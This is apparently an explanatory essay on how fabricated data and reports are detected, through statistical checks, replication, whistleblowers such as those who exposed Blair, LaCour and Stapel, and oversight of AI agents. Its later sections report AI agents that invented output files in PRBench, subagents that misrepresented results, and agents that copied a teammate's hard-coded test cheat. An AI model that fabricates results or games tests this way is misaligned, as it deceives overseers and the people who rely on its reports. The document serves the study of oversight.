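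Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the real averages and standard deviations almost exactly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, giving its patients an average score of 4.9 for independence at admission when the real average was 15.9. None of the models reliably reproduced the relations between variables. The table gives three of the correlations. A correlation can range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no consistent relation.

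| Pair of variables | Real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Days until surgery and days until rehabilitation | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Independence at admission and at discharge | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Patients who stay longer in hospital naturally receive more rehabilitation, but in Claude's data the two were almost unrelated. Claude's data also included 24 patients who received more rehabilitation than their days in hospital should have allowed. In other ways its patients were too predictable. A formula fitted to them explained 63 percent of the variation in their independence at discharge, compared with 26 percent for the real patients.

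Someone with only a table of averages would have had little chance of noticing any of this in Gemini's data. The study probably understates what a determined fabricator could do, because each model made only one attempt, without the real correlations or any incentive to avoid detection.

Images have become hard to judge by eye. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* cites a survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones. They were right 40 to 51 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Searching for duplicates doesn't help either if every fake image is new. Proofig has added a detector for AI-generated images, but Vinu Sankar Sadasivan, a computer scientist who tests such detectors by attacking them, told Gerhard that none is reliable all the time, especially against someone trying to evade it.

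### Whether the tests will keep working

*Scientific slop*, an article about AI and genetics research, argues that forensic investigators are likely to lose their arms race with fabricators. Investigators look for copied images, odd digits and data that are too clean, but AI can generate realistic noise. Inventing data takes little effort, while checking them often requires raw files, instruments or biological samples. A fabricator can also run the published tests on a fake dataset and adjust it until it passes.

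Some AI-written papers may be worthless, yet their data would pass every test in this section because the numbers are real. In *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, Barnett and Spick (2026) describe businesses that use AI to run public health data through many combinations of variables and publish whatever results come out. Barnett and Spick estimate that, for some datasets, these papers outnumber legitimate ones by ten to one.

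The best reason to expect some tests to keep working is that a fabricator has to get so many relations between variables right. A dataset with 12 variables has 66 pairs, and one with 30 has 435. A checker can test any of these pairs after the data have been fabricated. Data Colada found a psychology dataset in which people who reported more shame tended to report less embarrassment, although the two feelings normally go together. An honest researcher gets these relations right without trying, because the data come from real people.

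Programs that invent data may also leave patterns that people wouldn't think to look for. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* describes an experiment with genetic measurements from 100 real tumour samples and 50 fake ones. Computer programs made the fakes by drawing random numbers, resampling real values or estimating missing values. A machine-learning system could identify the fakes with almost perfect accuracy from how often different digits occurred. But it was trained on samples labelled as real or fake, and an investigator usually has no examples of an unknown fabricator's fakes.

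Checks on the relations between variables can also fail. A fabricator who has a real dataset can change only the column that matters, which preserves all the other relations. In a new field, nobody may know what relations to expect. Still, inventing a convincing dataset is much harder than inventing a convincing table of averages, so these checks will probably remain useful for longer than digit tests or the GRIM test.

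Besides using statistics, an overseer can check the agent's log, which may show the command that created an invented file. If the data came from elsewhere, the overseer can compare them with records the agent never saw. Suppose the library trial's daily visitor counts arrived in a spreadsheet with no history. A program could easily produce counts with sensible averages, random last digits and quieter Mondays. It would be much harder to make those counts match the number of books borrowed each evening, or reflect the night a burst pipe closed the Northgate branch.

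## Having rivals or independent teams redo the work

A checker can examine a report's sources and data without repeating the work behind it, but competitors sometimes repeat that work because they want the same story or hope to build on the same finding. Two well-known fabricators, one in journalism and one in political science, were caught this way, although their rivals had not set out to expose anyone.

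### How a competitor recognised Jayson Blair's story

On 18 April 2003 the *San Antonio Express-News* published an article by Macarena Hernández about Juanita Anguiano, a Texas woman whose son was missing in Iraq. Eight days later *The New York Times* ran a front-page story by Jayson Blair about Anguiano. Its dateline, the place where the reporter worked on the story, was Los Fresnos, Anguiano's home town.

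Hernández read Blair's story that morning and recognised passages she had written. According to *After the Hurricane* (Anders, 2004), she also noticed a detail that copying couldn't explain: Blair described Anguiano's pride in the Martha Stewart furniture on her patio, but Hernández had seen it still in its box.

Two other people spotted the resemblance the same weekend. Hernández's editor, Robert Rivard, read the *Times* at a cabin with no phone or internet and had to wait until Monday to compare the articles. Manuel Roig-Franzia of *The Washington Post* had flown to Texas to write about the same family, and in an account reprinted by the Press Herald he recalls laying the two articles side by side at dinner and underlining what they had in common.

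Roig-Franzia suggested that the *Post* write about it, but he didn't want to expose a fellow reporter himself. His newsroom wasn't very interested at first, and one veteran told him, "I've seen worse." The paper took up the story only after an editor showed the executive editor printouts of both articles.

Meanwhile Hernández phoned the recruiter who had hired both her and Blair as interns at the *Times*, and Rivard complained to the paper. According to Mnookin (2004), Blair told his editor, Jim Roberts, that he had mixed up his notes, and told Hernández that their quotations might match because Anguiano's daughter had translated for her mother. Anguiano spoke English, so Hernández realised that Blair had never met her.

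Blair's editors took longer to reach that conclusion. He brought them what he said were his notes from Los Fresnos, and Roberts wondered whether the problem was sloppiness or plagiarism. It didn't occur to him that Blair might not have gone to Texas. On 1 May Blair resigned instead of producing expense reports to prove the trip. That afternoon a *Times* reporter, Jacques Steinberg, reached Anguiano by phone and asked her several times whether she was sure Blair hadn't visited, and she said she was.

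Hernández recognised parts of Blair's story because he had copied them from her article. If he had invented the interview without using her article, she might still have wondered about the furniture, but she would have had much less evidence to show an editor.

### What the *Times* found in its own records

The *Times* assigned five reporters, three editors and a few researchers to examine Blair's career, as Mnookin (2005) recounts in *Setting the Agenda*. They started with the 73 articles he had written since October 2002, when he began reporting national news. They phoned people who appeared in the articles and compared the datelines with Blair's expense reports and other company records.

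Blair had claimed expenses at shops and restaurants in Brooklyn while his stories placed him in other states. Steinberg told Mnookin that the team tried to work out whether someone who had eaten breakfast in Brooklyn could have reached Washington by the afternoon. The team also found signs that Blair had been on another floor of the *Times* building when he emailed the national editor about his progress on an assignment.

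On the evening of 5 May the team suspected about six articles. By the end of the night, Steinberg and a colleague had found problems in more than 30. Fox News reported that the paper's published review counted at least 36 out of 73, including articles with plagiarism and other faults as well as invention. Some of the inventions were small, such as the view of tobacco fields from the porch of a soldier's family in West Virginia. Others could have affected a criminal case. Blair described a videotape of police questioning a suspect in a series of sniper killings, but no such tape existed, according to iMediaEthics' *Jayson Blair .com*.

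The paper already had Blair's expense reports, and it took the team only a few days to see that they contradicted his articles. Nobody had compared the two before because nobody suspected that he hadn't travelled. Editors did know he was unreliable, and in April 2002 the head of local news had written to newsroom administrators that they had to stop him writing for the paper.

Howell Raines, the executive editor of The New York Times, argued that newspaper editing is designed to catch honest mistakes and can't stop someone determined to lie. Sean Aday, who studied the media at George Washington University, partly agreed. He told RFE/RL (2003) that editors didn't have time to check Jayson Blair's work, but that senior editors had ignored a warning about Blair and promoted him. Lack of time is a weaker reason not to check an AI agent's work, because a program can compare the agent's report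 with its log.

### Broockman and Kalla try to extend a famous study

In December 2014 the journal *Science* published a study of political persuasion by Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University, and Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles. The study reported that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters feel much more warmly towards gay people, and that the effect lasted over a year. Earlier research had mostly found that political opinions are hard to change, and newspapers covered the study widely.

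David Broockman, a graduate student at Berkeley, had seen the results before publication and wanted to run his own version, according to Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025). The cost puzzled him. LaCour seemed to have paid about 10,000 people around $100 each, or about a million dollars in total, far more than most graduate students can spend. In 2013 Broockman phoned the survey firm he thought LaCour had used and asked whether it could do something similar. He didn't mention LaCour, so he didn't learn from the call that the firm had never heard of the study.

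Broockman later saw LaCour's data and found them suspiciously orderly. Friends and advisers told him to keep quiet, because a young researcher who challenges other people's work can get a reputation as a troublemaker. He and a fellow student, Joshua Kalla, planned their own study anyway.

According to *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015), Broockman and Kalla launched a small pilot on 6 May 2015. LaCour had reported that more than 12 percent of the voters he invited agreed to take part, but the pilot's response rate was notably lower. They thought the survey firm might know a better way to recruit people, so on 15 May they contacted it and asked for the employee they believed had worked with LaCour. The firm said it didn't know the project, had never employed anyone of that name and couldn't have carried out many of the procedures in LaCour's paper.

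They went back to the data that day. LaCour's voters had rated their feelings towards gay people from 0 to 100 in several rounds of questions. Broockman suspected that someone had taken the first round of answers from a 2012 national survey that LaCour was known to have access to. Kalla found a copy of that survey among the files for an unrelated paper, and the answers matched. For any score on the scale, the share of people at or below it differed by less than one percentage point between the two datasets. When Broockman and colleagues compared LaCour's data with surveys from Philadelphia, Miami and three rounds of a national election study, the largest gap in each comparison was between 17 and 28 points.

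LaCour's voters supposedly all lived in Los Angeles County, yet their answers resembled those of a national survey's full sample more closely than those of its Californians. Real people often choose round numbers such as 50, but the scores in the later rounds looked like the first round's with random numbers added. Not one person out of thousands had changed their mind by a surprising amount. Broockman and colleagues wrote that no single irregularity was conclusive, but together the irregularities suggested that someone could have made the dataset by sampling the national survey and adding noise.

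Green asked *Science* to retract the paper on 19 May, four days after the phone call, and the journal did so later that month. LaCour stood by the study but couldn't produce the raw data. He wrote that he had destroyed them to comply with university policy. Bartlett (2015) points out in *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* that the policy required him to delete only information that identified people.

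### What the rivals knew

Alexander Coppock, a graduate student at Columbia, checked LaCour's work before publication, after Green asked him to help analyse the data. He went through the code carefully and praised the analysis as principled and straightforward. But he was working from a "clean" dataset that LaCour had supplied, so his check might have caught an error in the calculations but would not have revealed that the survey was invented.

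Broockman and Kalla knew how hard it is to get strangers to answer a survey because they had just tried. Hernández had spent hours with Anguiano. Both cases depended on practical details, such as a response rate or furniture still in its box, that an editor or a reviewer would have had little reason to question.

These people all had reasons to pay close attention, though none of them was looking for a fraud. Hernández was angry that Blair had taken her work. Broockman and Kalla were about to spend money on a method they couldn't get to work. Adam Penenberg of *Forbes* began checking Stephen Glass's hacker story because he wanted to follow it up. Juan Moreno travelled to Arizona to check Claas Relotius's reporting because his own name was also on the article.

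The decisive evidence was also outside the author's control. Blair could fill a notebook and LaCour could supply a tidy dataset, but neither could control what Anguiano or the survey firm would tell a caller.

### Why a failed replication rarely exposes fraud

After most failed replications, the two teams argue about why their results differ, and nobody learns whether the original data were real. Broockman and Kalla were able to learn this from a phone call.

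A failed replication has many possible innocent explanations. The first result may have been a fluke, the second study may have been too small, or the second team may have changed something important. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien, 2019) shows that researchers who repeat a study have enough freedom in how they design and analyse it that they can easily produce a false failure while still appearing rigorous. They may also have an incentive to do so, because overturning a famous result attracts more attention than confirming it.

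A failed replication is weak evidence of fraud, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 of 1,000 published findings rest on invented data. Other teams try to repeat all 1,000, and they fail with 70 percent of the invented findings and 40 percent of the honest ones. That makes 14 failures from invented data and 392 from honest research, so only about 3 percent of the failures would involve fabrication, hardly more than the 2 percent among all the findings.

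Experts are good at thinking of innocent explanations. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls on the political science site Good Authority how he explained LaCour's enormous effect. He reasoned that opinion on same-sex marriage was changing quickly and that many Californians were going to change their minds anyway.

A successful replication can be just as misleading. NASW (2016), an American association of science writers, noted that Broockman and Kalla's own later canvassing study supported the idea that face-to-face conversations can change minds. If they had compared only their conclusion with LaCour's, his paper might have seemed more credible.

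The low response rate helped expose LaCour because it led Broockman and Kalla to ask exactly how he had done the work. Anyone whose replication fails can likewise ask for the supplier's name, the dates or the invoice. An honest researcher can usually supply most of these details, and false ones are hard to explain away.

### AI agents that invented their output files

A second team redoing a computer simulation can often start from the same method and settings, which removes many innocent reasons for a different answer. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 30 published physics papers. The tasks came from more than 20 research groups at Peking University. For each paper, experts first reproduced the results. The agent then received the paper and instructions, wrote its own code and produced files of numbers. A grading agent compared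 these with the experts' results, which the first agent couldn't see while it worked.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34 percent overall. It scored 78 percent for understanding the methods but 21 percent for the accuracy of its numbers. No agent fully reproduced any paper. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably score higher.

In several tasks, the agents invented data. An agent would write a plausible simulation that crashed, ran too slowly or did not converge. It then filled the output files using a simpler formula, a fitted curve or numbers typed into the code, instead of finding out why the simulation had failed. The instructions forbade typed-in results.

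One task involved a method for simulating large numbers of interacting quantum particles. The method starts with a rough warm-up calculation, then improves the answer by sweeping back and forth along the chain of particles. In the agent's code, the stage labelled as the sweep only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that produced the graphs didn't use any of the simulation's results and instead drew smooth curves from formulas with constants the agent had chosen. The files had the right format, but in several graphs the values were wrong by factors of ten or more.

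Comparing these numbers with the experts' results could show that they were wrong, but not why. Many other wrong numbers in *PRBench* came from honest attempts. In one task the agent left out a step and shifted a laser pulse so far in time that the output showed almost nothing. A grader had to read the code to tell a bug like this from a fabricated result.

More carefully invented data might also have passed the comparison. The agents had the original papers and their figures, so an agent could have read values off a published graph and written them into its file. *PRBench* doesn't report how often agents invented data, and its examples are probably the easier ones to find, because the numbers were so far off.

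Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually lose track of their instructions during long tasks. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. One test would be to repeat the rule against typed-in results halfway through a task. An agent may also have learned in training that a complete set of files earns a better score than an admission of failure. An overseer can reduce the incentive to fabricate by accepting "the simulation did not finish" as a valid result.

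### What someone can rerun cheaply

Most of the *PRBench* tasks needed a few hours of computing at most, because Qiu and colleagues left out papers that would take longer. Other kinds of work are much harder to repeat:

| Work | What a second team needs | Innocent reasons for a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation on existing data | The data and a description of the method | Different treatment of missing values |
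| Computer simulation | The method, the settings and computing time | Random numbers, or details the first team left out |
| Interview | The same person's time | People forget, or put things differently |
| Survey or field trial | New participants, money and often months | Different people, place or season |
| Laboratory experiment | Equipment, materials and skilled staff | Small differences in materials or technique |

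To check a calculation, the overseer can either rerun the agent's program or have someone write a new one. Rerunning it takes almost no effort and shows whether the reported numbers came from that program. But it wouldn't have caught the invented curves in *PRBench*, because the scripts would have drawn the same curves again.

A new program, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, is more likely to expose them. It can also catch omissions that readers can't see in the report. The library report claimed that visits rose by 9 percent across four branches, and left out a fifth where visits fell. A second analyst who received the raw counts for all five branches would get a lower figure, and the two analysts would soon find out why. The second analyst would also notice that the 12.4 percent increase belonged to Southgate, not Northgate. But the analyst couldn't tell from the counts that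 Ruth Hallam never gave an interview.

The overseer can look for typed-in results with less work by changing the input in a way that should have an obvious effect and running the agent's program again. If someone doubles Southgate's visits in a copy of the spreadsheet and the reported total stays the same, the program isn't using those figures. This test can't show that the original spreadsheet was real or that the program analyses the data correctly.

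Repeating all of someone's interviews or fieldwork is rarely worthwhile. The *Times* checked whether Blair could have been where he claimed to be and phoned some of the people he had written about, rather than sending reporters to redo all of his assignments. Broockman and Kalla learned more from one call to a survey firm than they could have from months of canvassing.

### Who would recheck a report with one reader

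Blair's story was on a front page, where Hernández, Rivard and Roig-Franzia all saw it within a day. LaCour's paper was in one of the world's most prominent journals, and other researchers wanted to use his method. Most reports by AI agents won't be read by rivals or by researchers who want to use their methods. If an official asks an agent for a report on library opening hours, no rival will see it, and nobody will try to publish a better one.

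Someone may still have a stake in the answer. Suppose the report recommends moving staff from Southgate to keep Northgate open late. Southgate's manager knows how busy the building is and has a strong reason to check the figures. The official could send the manager the report and the raw counts before deciding. The manager may exaggerate the faults, so the official should ask the manager to point to a specific number or record that is wrong.

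If no rival has a motive to redo the work, the overseer has to pay someone to repeat the analysis or instruct another AI agent to do it. An agent needs no personal motive and has no career to risk by contradicting the first one. However, two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake. The second agent should get the question and the data but not the first one's answer, since anyone who knows the expected result may stop looking for errors after reaching it.

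Redoing every report could double the cost, so an overseer might redo a random sample. Suppose an agent writes 200 reports, ten of them contain an invented result, and each report has a one in ten chance of selection. Even if redoing a report always exposes an invention, the overseer has a 35 percent chance of missing all ten. Random selection is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether an agent has a habit of inventing results, but a poor way to protect any particular decision. If the city is about to spend millions of pounds based on one report, someone should redo that report.

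## Reports from people and agents on the inside

Members of a team may already know what a second team could learn only by repeating the work. A colleague in the laboratory sees the raw data before anyone has tidied them, or notices that there aren't any. This is probably why counts of who exposed a fraud so often include collaborators and employees. But going from a first doubt to a formal report can take time, and it took the people who caught Diederik Stapel more than a year.

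### How Stapel kept his students away from the data

Stapel was a professor of social psychology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and, from 2010, dean of his faculty. After his exposure in 2011, the three universities where he had worked each set up a committee. Their joint interim report, *Interim-rapportage inzake door prof. dr. D.A. Stapel gemaakte inbreuk op wetenschappelijke integriteit* (Levelt, Groenhuijsen and colleagues, 2011), describes his usual method of fabricating data. He and a student spent weeks designing an experiment. The student prepared the questionnaires, the pictures and the sweets for the participants, and often, at Stapel's request, a table of the results they expected. The materials were loaded into Stapel's car, supposedly for delivery to a school, but no school took part. A few weeks later the student received a finished data file in which most of the predictions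 were confirmed.

Stapel did real preparation for experiments he never ran, which made the rest of his account easy to believe. He scheduled them around exams and school holidays. He never named the schools, but he gave details about them that people could check on the internet, and some did. When students asked to run an experiment or watch one, he told them their time was better spent on analysis and writing, and that the schools would deal only with him. When they asked for the completed questionnaires, he said the schools had already typed in the answers and nobody had room to store the paper. According to *Dutch 'Lord of the Data' Forged Dozens of Studies* (2011), he threatened or insulted some of those who asked for raw data.

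Stapel's students were therefore insiders who knew unusually little about what was normal. Each worked with him alone, and many assumed that all social psychologists worked this way. His colleagues in Tilburg agreed that doctoral students should collect their own data, but none of them knew that his didn't. At the University of Groningen, where he had worked earlier, some young researchers envied those who got ready-made data from him. Levelt and colleagues think the fraud would have been harder if each student had had a second supervisor, or if students had worked in teams and found out that some of them never collected any data.

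### What the junior researchers collected

In the spring of 2010 a graduate student noticed anomalies in three experiments that Stapel had supposedly run for him. When he asked for the raw data, Stapel said he no longer had them. Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists* quotes Yudhijit Bhattacharjee's account of what happened next, from *The New York Times Magazine*. At the university gym, the student mentioned his worries to a young professor, who began attending Stapel's laboratory meetings. The professor was struck that no study ever failed, because in his experience about half do.

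The professor then proposed a joint project so that he could see one of Stapel's datasets up close. They designed studies of whether reminding people of the financial crisis makes them more generous. In February 2011 Stapel reported that everything had worked. The professor found inconsistencies that convinced him Stapel was inventing the data. He asked a senior colleague in the United States for advice, and the colleague told him he needn't feel obliged to report it.

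The student didn't drop the matter. That spring another graduate student went through datasets that Stapel had given to students and postdocs over several years, and in one of them she found two nearly identical rows. The committees later listed similar oddities, including columns that proved to be copies of each other once someone sorted the file, and supposedly independent repetitions of a study that had exactly the same averages and standard deviations. Stapel apparently typed in many numbers by guesswork and pasted others, so anyone with several of his files had a good chance of finding a fault, much better than that of someone reading one published paper.

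The two students decided to tell the head of department, Marcel Zeelenberg, but he was Stapel's friend, so one of them first tested him by describing an invented case of fraud as if it were real. Zeelenberg was outraged. The students then waited until late August to tell him about Stapel, when they would all be at a conference in London and he couldn't go straight to Stapel. Zeelenberg informed the rector, the head of the university, who spoke to the whistleblowers himself. Tilburg suspended Stapel in early September.

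Willem Levelt, who chaired the Tilburg committee, later gave the final count in a letter to *The Psychologist*. The committees had examined 137 publications and found 55 fraudulent papers and another ten with serious evidence of fraud. Ten dissertations by Stapel's students were also based at least partly on invented data.

### Why the earlier warnings led nowhere

The committees credit three junior researchers with the successful report. Three others had already raised concerns with members of staff, and two professors had noticed data that looked too good to be true, but nobody followed up on any of this.

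Stapel's standing was one reason his fabrication wasn't caught sooner. When colleagues called his results too good to be true, they generally meant it as praise. Those who couldn't reproduce an effect blamed their own lack of skill, and Stapel gave no help to a student whose replications showed no effect.

Another reason was that Tilburg's confidential adviser on research integrity, whom they were supposed to tell, was the rector. Dutch national rules required each university to have an adviser who was not a dean or a member of the university's board. A student with a half-formed suspicion was unlikely to take it to one of the most powerful people in the university, particularly when the board openly supported Stapel. Students instead went to a professor they knew and had to hope that this professor wasn't too close to Stapel.

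Levelt and colleagues wrote that the six young researchers had shown more courage and alertness than the professors. But they also concluded that, before the final report, no university official had held evidence strong enough to require a formal investigation. Both can be true, because the doubts were scattered among eight people who mostly didn't know about each other. The committees recommended appointing an independent adviser. Such an adviser might have received several weak complaints about the same man and seen that together they were worth investigating.

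### The videotapes in Marc Hauser's laboratory

Marc Hauser, a psychologist at Harvard, studied how monkeys think. His laboratory kept videotapes of its experiments, so people who doubted him could watch the tapes. Tom Bartlett described what they did in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* in 2010, using a statement by a former research assistant.

In one experiment, researchers played rhesus monkeys a pattern of tones and then changed it. A monkey that looked towards the loudspeaker had presumably noticed the change. Hauser and a research assistant each watched the tapes and wrote down when the monkeys looked. Hauser's record clearly showed that the monkeys had noticed the change, but the assistant's showed no sign of it.

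A second assistant, who was analysing the results, wanted a third person to watch the tapes. Hauser objected in a series of irritated emails. The second assistant and a graduate student then watched the tapes without his permission, each keeping a separate record. Both agreed with the first assistant, and they found that Hauser had recorded head turns for monkeys that hadn't moved.

Other members of the laboratory had had similar disputes with Hauser. In 2007 some of them took their evidence to Harvard, which seized computers and records from the laboratory. In 2010 the university found him responsible for eight instances of misconduct, and he resigned the following year. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity concluded, among other things, that half the data in a graph in one of his 2002 papers were fabricated. Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct.

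An outside reviewer would have seen only a summary of Hauser's record. A person needed both records to see the disagreement and the tapes to settle it. Stapel's students had no tapes or questionnaires, so they had to argue from patterns in the numbers, which may be partly why they needed months.

### What whistleblowers risk

*Whistleblowing in Science* (De Peuter and Storms, 2021) reviews research on what happens to people who report misconduct. In the studies it cites, 60 to 67 percent of scientific whistleblowers suffered negative consequences, and 15 to 43 percent were pressured to drop their allegations. Colleagues labelled them troublemakers or questioned their mental stability. About 12 percent of the whistleblowers resigned. The most severe consequences were the least common, but a junior researcher can't know in advance how a case will turn out.

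Whistleblowers also report anxiety, poor sleep and strained marriages. Most of the health research is on people outside science, though, and some of it covers only those who went public. Roberta Sellaro, who with two colleagues reported a researcher at Leiden University, said in Mare's *For the whistle-blowers, the fraud is far from over* that the case had affected their careers, relationships and health.

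Reporting can hurt bystanders too. When the University of Wisconsin closed a laboratory whose head had falsified data, the lab's graduate students could continue elsewhere, but most had to start almost from scratch, and three gave up their research. David Marx lost all three of his publications when the Harvard psychologist Karen Ruggiero was found to have faked data. He then worked with Stapel and lost another seven, although he had done nothing wrong.

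Understandably, many people stay silent. About half of the researchers who knew of misconduct and did nothing said it was because they feared the personal consequences. De Peuter and Storms conclude that a formal duty to report would currently do more harm than good. Most whistleblowers say they would do it again, but they were already more willing to report than the people who stayed silent.

The timing of some reports also suggests that dependence keeps people quiet. One of the Leiden whistleblowers told Mare that they acted after obtaining more independent positions. At Radboud University, colleagues raised concerns about a scientist's data only after the university had dismissed him for another reason, according to Vox's *Former Radboud University scientist manipulated data; the university launches additional investigation*. They may have felt safer once he had gone, or they may only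 then have seen his files. Even a warning that eventually succeeds may be disbelieved at first, as Juan Moreno's was when he told editors at *Der Spiegel* about Claas Relotius.

### A supervising agent that checked its subagents

When AI agents work on a large task, the agent in charge, called the orchestrator, often hands parts of the work to subagents and combines what they return. The orchestrator is in much the same position as a laboratory head who receives results from students, except that it can open every file the subagents used.

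Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied such a team. They took the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

The experimenters also read the logs and found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented results. They had specifically instructed the orchestrator to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught all five errors, none of which reached the final draft.

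This is encouraging, but five is a small number. An orchestrator that caught only 55 percent of misreports would still catch five in a row about one time in twenty. Kirgis and colleagues could count only the misreports they noticed, and one that deceived the orchestrator might have deceived them too. They didn't run the same projects without the instruction to double-check, so nobody knows how much it helped. An overseer could measure this by inserting 20 false results into subagents' reports, with and without the instruction, and counting how many the orchestrator catches each time.

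In the same experiment, the agents consulted an internal critic but changed little in response. Each agent could use a subagent that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a submission to a leading conference. Over many rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised several objections the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When an outside reviewing tool was more favourable, they gave its verdict too much weight. The agents seem to have been better at correcting a false result than at accepting that a whole approach had failed.

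### Agents that copied a teammate's cheat

Other experiments suggest that agents can also join a colleague's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could submit correct code anyway, report the test, or dishonestly break the instructions by writing code that produced whatever answer the test expected. This last option is close to typing an invented result into a file, as some of the agents in *PRBench* did.

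Agents in a team could open a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Most of the detailed results come from GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7 percent |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4 percent |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94 percent |
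| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34 percent |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning against it | 82 percent |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20 percent |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The jump to 94 percent is far too large to be explained by differences between experiments. Vaid also found increases in other OpenAI models and two open models.

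An accepted cheat may act as permission for other agents, which often cited the acceptance when they explained their choice. It also gives them working code for a test that no honest solution can pass, and the reviewer's results suggest that this matters too. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. An overseer who catches a fabrication should therefore probably remove it from the files that other agents read and keep a copy elsewhere, rather than just mark it as rejected.

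Vaid also tested what happens when an honest agent speaks up. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat. The number fell to 12 with one warning in the team's chat, and to 2 with a second warning. A note that an honest agent left above its own code in the shared record made almost no difference. Warnings also helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. A model can therefore be a reliable whistleblower in at least one setting, but other Claude models may not be. Vaid cites another experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

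Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all of the tasks were programming problems that an agent couldn't pass honestly. An agent writing about library visits can usually finish honestly, but it may not be able to if somebody demands a figure for a branch whose counter was broken.

Vaid's agents were peers doing the same task, each trying to pass the same test. The orchestrator in the other experiment had a different job, which was to check results, and it gained nothing by copying a false one. That may explain why it caught its subagents' misreports, although the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

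### Training a model to confess

Of all the insiders, the agent that did the work has the most direct access to what happened. But asking it whether its report is true may not work, because if developers rewarded it for appearing to succeed, it may have learned to hide its failures. OpenAI researchers tried to get around this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

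After the model answers, it is asked to write a separate confession, in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, states whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. During training, another language model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the score for the original answer, so admitting to a cheat doesn't lower that score. The method depends on honesty being the easiest way to get a good score for the confession.

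The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing facts or exploiting a faulty test. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. The share of violations it failed to confess must be higher, because the 4.4 percent is a share of all cases, including many in which the model behaved well. If it had broken its instructions in half of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about 9 percent of its violations.

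When a model failed to confess, the cause usually seemed to be confusion rather than an attempt to hide something. This limits how well confessions can catch fabrication. A model that takes a shortcut can usually report it, because its work shows signs of the shortcut. But when a model produces a false reference as fluently as a true one, nothing in its work marks the reference as false. It may then have nothing to confess, so the overseer still has to look up the reference.

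Stapel's confession was incomplete. He marked the journal articles that contained invented data, but when the committees sent him a second list, mainly of book chapters, he said he was physically and mentally unable to respond. The committees had to examine everything themselves. An overseer can use an agent's confession to decide where to look first, but shouldn't treat the lack of an admission as evidence that the remaining work is sound.

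### Giving an agent someone to tell

Fear of retaliation kept many people quiet in Tilburg and elsewhere, and agents presumably don't have that fear. But a student in Stapel's department could compare Stapel's data with what she had seen in other laboratories, while copies of one model have had the same training and may all find the same excuse convincing. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that bad behaviour may arise in many copies of a model at once, and that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each is safe alone. Using a different company's model as the checker reduces this risk, though two companies may train their models on much of the same text. Any checking agent could also make little effort and report no problems, so the overseer should sometimes plant known errors for it to find.

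Who receives the report also matters. If a subagent can report a problem only to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator wrote the false sentence, the subagent is like a student who can report Stapel only to Stapel. The overseer should give every agent a way to message a person directly, and should store these messages where the other agents can't delete them.

Suppose several agents wrote the library report. One loaded the visitor counts for all five branches, and another wrote that only four had usable counts. The first agent could catch the omission, but it may never see the final text. The overseer can send it the finished report and ask which of the data it handled are missing or wrong. The agent should name the file and row for each complaint, so that someone can check in a minute or two whether the fifth branch's counts were usable.

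## Objections from the people who are quoted

People quoted in a report usually know whether they spoke to its author, even if they know nothing about how it was written. Ruth Hallam could tell that her quote in the library report was made up without seeing the agent's log. But to expose it, she would have to see the report, think the quote worth objecting to, and reach someone who would act. This also assumes that she exists, and fabricators often invent the speaker as well as the words.

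### Why Jayson Blair's subjects kept quiet

When *The New York Times* exposed Jayson Blair in 2003, many people in his articles already knew he had written falsehoods about them. The Los Angeles Times' *Subjects Seem Unfazed by a Reporter's Misdeeds* explains why so few had complained.

Some of the people in Blair's articles had never seen them. Blair described Donald and Glenda Nelson at their kitchen table, reading a letter from Jessica Lynch, a soldier captured in Iraq. Donald Nelson, a coal miner, had never spoken to the *Times* and saw no reason to read it. Juanita Anguiano, whose interview Blair had copied from Macarena Hernández's article, knew only that strangers in New York and Boston had begun writing to promise prayers.

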